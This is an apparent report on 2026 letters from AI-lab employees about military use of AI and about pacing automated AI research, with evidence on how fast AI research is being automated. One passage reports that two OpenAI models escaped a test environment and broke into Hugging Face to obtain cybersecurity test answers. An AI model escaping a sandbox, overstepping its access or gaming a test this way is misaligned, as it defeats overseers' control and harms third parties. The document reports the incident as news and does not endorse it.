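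The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A lab that refuses alone loses the contract, and the military gets an unrestricted model anyway. The signers were betting that the companies were in an assurance game, in which each would refuse if it were confident the other would too, and that doubt about each other was the main obstacle to a joint refusal.

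More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers said they had no affiliation with any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let signers stay publicly anonymous. By Monday 2 March, The New American counted 691 signers from Google and 96 from OpenAI, all current staff. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

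Most of the signers were from Google, but the OpenAI group was probably larger relative to its company. Axios put the workforce of Google's parent, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so the March signers made up about a third of one per cent of Alphabet's staff and at least one per cent of OpenAI's. Both shares were far smaller than that of the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, and these signers, unlike those in 2023, did not threaten to leave. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had separately written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

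### The "supply chain risk" designation

Hegseth carried out his threat on 27 February, announcing that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notice of 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. But the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

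Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness.

The courts disagreed over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation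 Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, but contractors still faced legal risk if they relied on its models.

The Washington ruling also matters to other labs. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the same law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab that follows the signers' advice therefore risks action under that law as well as the loss of a contract.

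### What OpenAI and Google agreed

Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). The same day, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits use "for all lawful purposes", essentially the language Anthropic had rejected. Another clause bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintained that the deal still protected its red lines. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board, and that it would keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract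 referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so the government could not escape the limits by loosening those laws and policies later.

The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof of these protections. Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that the Pentagon would accept the same two limits from OpenAI after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed over them. OpenAI's version may have restricted the Pentagon less, or the dispute with Anthropic may have grown to involve more than the wording.

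On 2 March OpenAI published new language for the contract. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Sources said the next day that the two sides had not yet signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

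The revision is the closest thing to a success the signers can claim. It came four days after their letter and addressed one of their two concerns. But customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and staff dissent at OpenAI was not limited to the letter. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and Nolan attributes Altman's change of course to the backlash as a whole.

Google took longer to reach an agreement with the military. On 27 April hundreds of its AI researchers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, which went further than the February signers had (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google nevertheless agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the April letter had around a thousand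 signatures by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

The Google agreement states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block something lawful the government wants to do. He saw no such duty in the OpenAI contract, though OpenAI had published less of its text. On that evidence, Google's agreement has weaker terms than OpenAI's, even though Google staff supplied most of the February signatures.

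Google employees had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened staff, and that organising was harder because Google had shut down internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also now point out that its competitors had already agreed to similar terms, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

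These risks expose a weakness in the February signers' reasoning. Knowing that a rival shares one's principles does not help much when the customer can punish companies that refuse and reward the first to sign. Altman had publicly stated OpenAI's position, yet the company signed a deal the same day.

### Was the letter a precedent?

The letter was not the first to bring together employees of fiercely competing companies, though TechRadar found it notable for doing so. Fortune (2016) reported that more than 100 employees of Google, Twitter, Salesforce and other technology companies pledged in December 2016 not to help the incoming Trump administration build a registry of people by religion. Both AI letters of 2024 also had signers from more than one lab.

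The court brief of March 2026 is the most likely follow-up to the letter, since employees of the same two companies took up the same cause less than two weeks later. Nolan notes that the brief followed the letter, but that does not establish that the same people organised both. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* links the Amazon group to the Pentagon dispute, listing Amazon Employees for Climate Justice among the worker groups behind a different open letter, posted on 27 February.

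No such link is known between *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) and *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). The February organisers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company, whereas lab employees published the July letter. Some people may well have signed both, but the anonymous signatures make a full comparison impossible. Supporters of both letters hoped to create common knowledge, but so did the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement, so this shared aim is not evidence that the first letter led to the second.

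## Pacing the Frontier, July 2026: its text and its signatories

The February letter concerned what the military could do with the labs' models. Five months later, employees of Google and OpenAI, together with hundreds from Anthropic and dozens from Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which concerned how fast the labs should build the next models. Unlike the pause letter of March 2023, which addressed the same question, *Pacing the Frontier* had the signatures of the top scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, and its signers asked for much less.

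### The weeks before publication

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). On the day of publication, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The next day, according to Axios, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

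The idea behind the statement predates the break-in, though the break-in may well have helped the organisers collect signatures. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI development if automated research kept speeding it up, which is close to the wording the signers adopted. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic commented on the statement's website only to link to his March essay about restraining AI development. Of the 70 signers who had left public comments by the end of the first day, only Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the break-in. The others wrote mostly about how fast progress had become or the race between companies and between countries.

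### The statement, clause by clause

The text is about 160 words long, in two short paragraphs and a request. The signers first agree that AI could make the future dramatically better, although nothing guarantees it. They then write that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signers are only reporting what the companies believe, and the belief is only that they "could" be close, so an employee who suspected her own company of exaggerating could still sign honestly.

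The signers themselves find it hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. A team can have control without understanding, if it can switch off a model whose behaviour it cannot explain, or understanding without control, if it knows exactly why a model misbehaves but has no reliable way to stop it. Faster research threatens both because people have less time to test each model if AI systems produce the next one sooner. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment that safety teams already had to sprint every few months to head off new risks, and that he expected them to hit problems at some point that needed more time.

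In the second paragraph, the signers therefore write that companies, governments and the public "may need the option to buy time". The extra time would be for dealing with "emerging risks", improving security and supervising AI development more closely. The signers hedge twice, since the option only "may" be needed and, even if available, could go unused. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google gave an example of what the time would be for, writing that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

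"Emerging risks" is the vaguest phrase in the paragraph. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that ordinary readers would think of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while signers could mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi, who quotes the complaint, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous on purpose and thinks the drafters were right to leave it that way.

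The signers say competition prevents anyone from gaining time, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with governments added as players, so an agreement among American companies would solve only part of the problem. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought such an agreement feasible and perhaps even straightforward, but considered an arms race with China a much larger threat. "Pacing the Frontier" mentions no country except the United States.

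The signers add that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, but they don't define either kind. Presumably technical tools would let one party check how fast another is developing AI, and governance tools would determine who sets the pace and what happens to anyone who exceeds it.

Before making their request, the signers refer to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", without naming it. They may have meant work by the US government. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. But monitoring releases would not be enough to pace automated research, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. In a related comment, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that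 rules applying only to public models may push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that no independent party can examine.

The request is a single sentence asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace "the frontier of automated AI development". Support could mean money, diplomacy or little more than a public endorsement. The signers leave the decision to use the tools for later.

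Those last words also make the tools' scope unclear. In the second paragraph the signers write about pacing progress across the frontier, but in the request they refer to the frontier of automated development. On a narrow reading, the tools would apply only to research that AI systems carry out, so they would not cover a lab that trained an enormous model with human researchers. On a broad reading, they would cover every leading lab's work, because all of it may soon be automated to some degree.

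### What the signers left out

Gold opened her report by writing, incorrectly, that the staff had urged the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Many of them would probably have refused to sign a letter that did so. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that the letter was "not a call to stop".

The signers did not ask any company to pause or slow down in July 2026 or by any later date. They named no mechanism, such as a treaty, an agency or a limit on computing power. They also did not say how fast progress would have to become, or how capable a model would have to be, before anyone used the tools, or who would decide. The text contains no promise by any company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but supporting a request to the government does not commit either of them to act if the government declines.

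Zvi thinks so many people were able to sign because "Pacing the Frontier" asks for preparation instead of action, uses "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone, or that anyone should slow down yet, can still want a reliable way to slow development.

There are also substantive reasons to leave out a threshold. In her comment, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, called pacing a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure. She warned that arbitrary thresholds would miss the true risks and stifle innovation, and she wanted rigorous measurement first. The unclear GPT-4 threshold in the 2023 pause letter supports her view.

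The request's vagueness also has a drawback, since a government could satisfy it with very little effort. An administration that funded a few studies of verification and sent officials to a conference could claim to have supported an international effort. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that people would need "much more clarity" on what the ability to pace meant.

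### Organisers, verification and the count

The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes them as the organisers. It is therefore unclear how much of the initiative came from the employees and who wrote the text.

Signers could appear by name or as "Anonymous" with only their employer shown. A plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) refers to "verified signatories", so the organisers apparently checked who was signing, but it is unclear how. The check matters most for the anonymous signers, whom outsiders cannot look up. The organisers knew more about some signers than they displayed.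 An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said, perhaps in jest, that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided his pseudonym was "cooler".

They also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies" a little loosely. The first day's list includes a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and a consultant to Anthropic, although SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all the signers worked at companies building frontier models. A handful of such cases doesn't meaningfully change the total.

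The list had 1,134 signers on 28 July. On 29 July the website showed 1,171 at one point, and Zvi counted 1,224 later in the day. Notebookcheck found 1,293 by the morning of 30 July, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. About 86% of those 1,324 people were on the list on the first day, and fewer than 200 joined during the next five days of news coverage, which suggests that the organisers had gathered most of the signatures before the public saw the text.

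### What share of each company signed

On the evening of 28 July the researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers from three companies with the number of people who worked there. Zvi reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
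| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Trask counted signers by searching the website for each company's name with a browser's find function. This counts every mention of the name, including repeats in a single person's entry, such as "Google DeepMind, Google", and mentions of OpenAI or Anthropic in comments. The plain-text copy of the list gives slightly lower figures for the same day: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. It also lists 62 from Meta, which Trask left out. Double counting could explain the difference, but so could people signing during the evening.

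The staff numbers are less reliable because they come from LinkedIn, which counts people who list a company as their employer. This misses employees without profiles and includes contractors who name the company and former staff who never updated their page. The error for OpenAI is probably modest, since Axios put its workforce at fewer than 10,000 in February.

The share of Google employees who signed is harder to calculate. Google's parent, Alphabet, has nearly 200,000 employees, so the figure of 10,219 must cover only part of the company, presumably Google DeepMind or something close to it. The 199 signers came from a wider group, which included a security officer at Google Cloud. They make up about 0.1% of Alphabet's staff. The signers who work at Google DeepMind make up less than 1.9% of that lab, if LinkedIn's figure for its size is accurate.

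Anthropic would probably still lead if all these errors were corrected. OpenAI would need to have about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of LinkedIn's figure, for 350 signers to make up 9.8% of its staff.

The share of all staff who signed may not be the most useful number, because it counts recruiters and salespeople the same as the researchers who train the models. Some recruiters and salespeople did sign, but Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on more senior staff at each company, and he notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. Nobody has published a figure for researchers alone.

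### The senior signers, and the missing ones

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did four of the company's other co-founders: chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's signers included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain. At Google DeepMind, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon signed on the first day, and co-founder Shane Legg was on the list by 30 July. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed.

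Many of these people run the work that a slowdown would restrict. Nicholas Joseph, for instance, leads pretraining at Anthropic. He wrote that he did not know where, if anywhere, the acceleration would top out, and that the ability to slow down deliberately seemed prudent. The June 2024 letter on the right to warn had no comparable signers. At least three of its signers, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed the 2026 letter. Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic.

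Three heads of AI companies signed: Amodei; Tantum Collins of Inherent, a small London lab; and Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The first day's list of signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis, Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

The absence of Altman and Hassabis is hard to read as opposition. Both had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and both had recently expressed views close to those of the signers, Altman in his podcast interview and Hassabis in an essay published earlier in July. According to SiliconANGLE, the essay proposed that the US government help set up a standards body to evaluate new models before their broad release. The two chief executives may have preferred to leave an employees' statement to the employees, or they may have been reluctant to sign a text that critics could cite against their companies' next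 training runs.

Zvi noted that xAI, Musk's lab and by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the signatories. Its absence matters because the plan depends on everyone slowing together. Still, Musk had endorsed the idea of a standards body, according to Gold, so the lack of signatures from his staff does not show how he would respond to a pacing proposal.

The list has a larger gap outside the United States. Four American companies employed 1,116 of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, so at most 18 worked for companies outside the country, including one anonymous employee of Mistral, a French lab. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people "in China & the US" and at the various labs see that all the others also think they need to slow down. The signatures could help employees of American labs see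 this about one another, but they give no evidence of what engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou think. Chinese officials probably would not take a list of their competitors' employees as a sign that the competitors will slow down.

### How far the signers disagree

Some signers want AI development to slow down soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared the point at which AI systems build ever better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".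 He considered it prudent to start building the trust and infrastructure for such a step, since nobody could build them at short notice.

Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, signed although he expects pacing to be extremely difficult and believes it could do more harm than good. Somebody may attempt it anyway, and he would rather they follow a plan researched beforehand than react suddenly to a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but he wants the option of pacing in case it becomes so.

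In his comment, Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only one. He hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". But he also wrote that many frontier capabilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both good and harmful purposes, in a way that may justify pacing "at this point". He is therefore more doubtful than Carroll about the remedy, but perhaps almost as worried about the present.

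The signers also differ over who should act. Schulman wanted the labs to begin without waiting for the government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, writing that the risks were too consequential to leave to voluntary industry commitments. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted. He opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he distrusts what any government might do with technology this powerful. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse.

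The signatories also differ on China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had indicated it wanted to collaborate on safety and that Americans should accept. The two positions are compatible if China agrees to a verifiable deal, but they diverge if it does not.

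Grace Atwood of Anthropic and Gao disagree even on what slowing down means. For Atwood, it means redirecting more of the industry's capacity to safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development. A government could not satisfy both with the same policy, because her version would leave the labs working as hard as ever and his would not.

All these people could sign the same sentence because it is about developing a way to slow AI development. Gao wants to use it, while Sawyer wants it to do less damage if somebody else does. Their agreement would probably not outlast the first serious proposal to slow down, when the signers would have to decide whether it was time and on whose authority to act. Until then, the agreement still has some value. For example, research on verification is useful to both men, and it has to come before any decision to slow down for that decision to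 work.

### What a signature shows about staff opinion

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". That describes Sawyer and Hadfield better than it does Clyde or Carroll. But neither Wildeford's conversations nor the signers' comments are a representative sample. Only about 6% of the first day's signers left a comment, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write one.

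A signature is good evidence that someone supports preparing tools for pacing and is willing to tell the organisers so, but it doesn't show that they want a slowdown now, expect a catastrophe or believe that fully automated research is near. The roughly 96% of staff in Trask's tally who had not signed did not necessarily oppose the statement. Some may not have seen it before it came out. Others may avoid public statements on principle, worry about their careers or think the text too weak, and some no doubt disagree with it.

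Signing also took more courage at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and four other co-founders signed, employees who joined them were agreeing with their management, and a few may have felt that they were expected to sign. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore a less reliable measure of independent opinion than it seems. Google and Meta employees signed without their chief executives, so each of their signatures is somewhat stronger evidence of independent opinion, although there were far fewer of them. Swante Scholz of Google was willing to be named when expressing a worry that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. In June 2024, the four current OpenAI employees who asked for the right to say such things all stayed anonymous, but two years later hundreds of their colleagues signed a public statement on the subject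 by name.

The military letter of February 2026, *We Will Not Be Divided*, gives a further reason for caution. By early March, 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees had signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* had 191 signatories from Google and 330 from OpenAI on its first day. Google's staff may care more about military contracts than about the pace of AI, and OpenAI's staff may care more about the pace. But the organisers of the July statement were looking for people at the frontier of AI development, who are a small part of Google's staff and a large part of OpenAI's. The numbers therefore depend on where the organisers looked as well as on what the staff think, and nobody can separate the two effects from the lists alone.

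An anonymous signer from Anthropic wrote that people outside the labs still suspect the talk of capabilities is marketing, while the debate inside is whether AI will advance itself "past our control in two years or four". If that view is typical, staff are considerably more alarmed than the statement's moderate wording suggests. The signatures can't confirm this, because both people who expect to lose control in two years and people who merely like to be prepared could have signed. Finding out how common each view is would require surveying a random sample of staff at each lab, including those who did not sign, and asking them separately whether they expect a loss of control and whether they would slow down now.

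## The claim that AI research is close to being automated

The argument in *Pacing the Frontier* starts from the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research". The companies do say this publicly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the month before the letter, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that an AI system able to develop its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

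The case for pacing depends on whether the companies are right, which is harder to establish. The signers' worry is well founded if AI systems already do much of the labs' research work, if this speeds up progress, and if faster progress produces AI systems that are better at research, which speed up progress further until people lose control. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. A lab can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster, and it can double its pace of progress without that pace continuing to accelerate.

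### How much of the research AI does

The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It considers this conservative, because its tracing has gaps and because ordinary software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Its executives have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026), while Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. The same article cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

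The labs are therefore well ahead of other programmers in the share of their code that AI writes, but that share doesn't measure who decided what to build. An engineer who describes a program in two sentences and approves the code Claude writes has still made the main decisions.

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model on a research task. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is superhuman performance on a narrow task, since people set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Anthropic warns against interpreting the result as a speed-up of real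 training runs.

Another test came closer to a whole research project. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored the results by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

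Anthropic thinks choosing what to do next is the part of research Claude does worst. To measure it, the company picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Neither set gives a fair comparison between models and researchers, because Anthropic chose one for the researchers' mistakes and the other for their successes, so the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

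In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the automation of all its research and development with a single index, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

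Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and used its own models to make the ratings. The records may give a lopsided picture of who did what, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do and researchers do some of their work, such as rejecting a bad idea, without writing it down. The index also measures share of work, not share of progress. If the remaining 74% includes most of the decisions that determine how good the next model is, Claude's contribution to that model is smaller than 26% suggests. Still, the same kind of error probably affected both the February and August ratings, so a rise this steep is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

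OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The figure counts running time, so a night spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a night spent on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

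OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The most convincing evidence may be attendance at office hours, which researchers wouldn't skip just to improve a statistic. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

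All these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot recompute them. Both companies sell the coding agents they are praising, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But a company that only wanted to impress customers would not have published how often its agents needed help. On balance, there is good evidence that AI does most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments at these two labs. There is little comparable evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta.

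### From more code to faster progress

Even a lab that automates all its coding may not speed up its research by much. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the whole project takes 64% as long as before, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60% as long, which would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

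Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, so the remaining work soon limits the overall speedup. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as engineers merged more code, and staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it thinks computing power may limit them more as other constraints ease.

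In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If coding used to be half of the work, and every project needs code and other work in a fixed ratio, then instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that either researchers can substitute code for other kinds of work, or the extra code is worth less. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and finds that, in all the standard economic models he considers, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output.

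That assumption is doubtful, because when labour is abundant, people use it for less valuable jobs. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the company did not gain four years of progress. A reader of Kwa's note described something similar on his own team, which could test more product ideas in code than before but found good ones about as often as it used to. Kwa also says that colleagues at METR disagree with him and that only Claude checked his mathematics.

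Surveys of researchers have not settled the matter. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and for leaving unclear what it meant by the claim and how strongly it believed it. METR (2026), in a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, also found a staff survey to be weak evidence. Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no", and METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

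Controlled studies, which compare developers' work with and without AI, can understate the benefit of AI, whereas polls of enthusiastic staff would tend to overstate it. METR (2026) explained in February that developers who expected the most from AI had become less likely to take part in its study, which was therefore probably missing the heaviest users.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Outsiders gave their own estimate three months later.

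METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published its findings on 5 November. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and details of how efficiently the company trained its models, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

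METR's main evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

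Benchmark scores could be rising faster for reasons other than AI. The obvious candidate is a faster increase in Anthropic's training compute, but METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this number very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. By a rough calculation, the estimate fits with what Anthropic said in August. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

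Anthropic's published estimates rose in the same period. According to Zvi, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The finding is hard to check because those models aren't public. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

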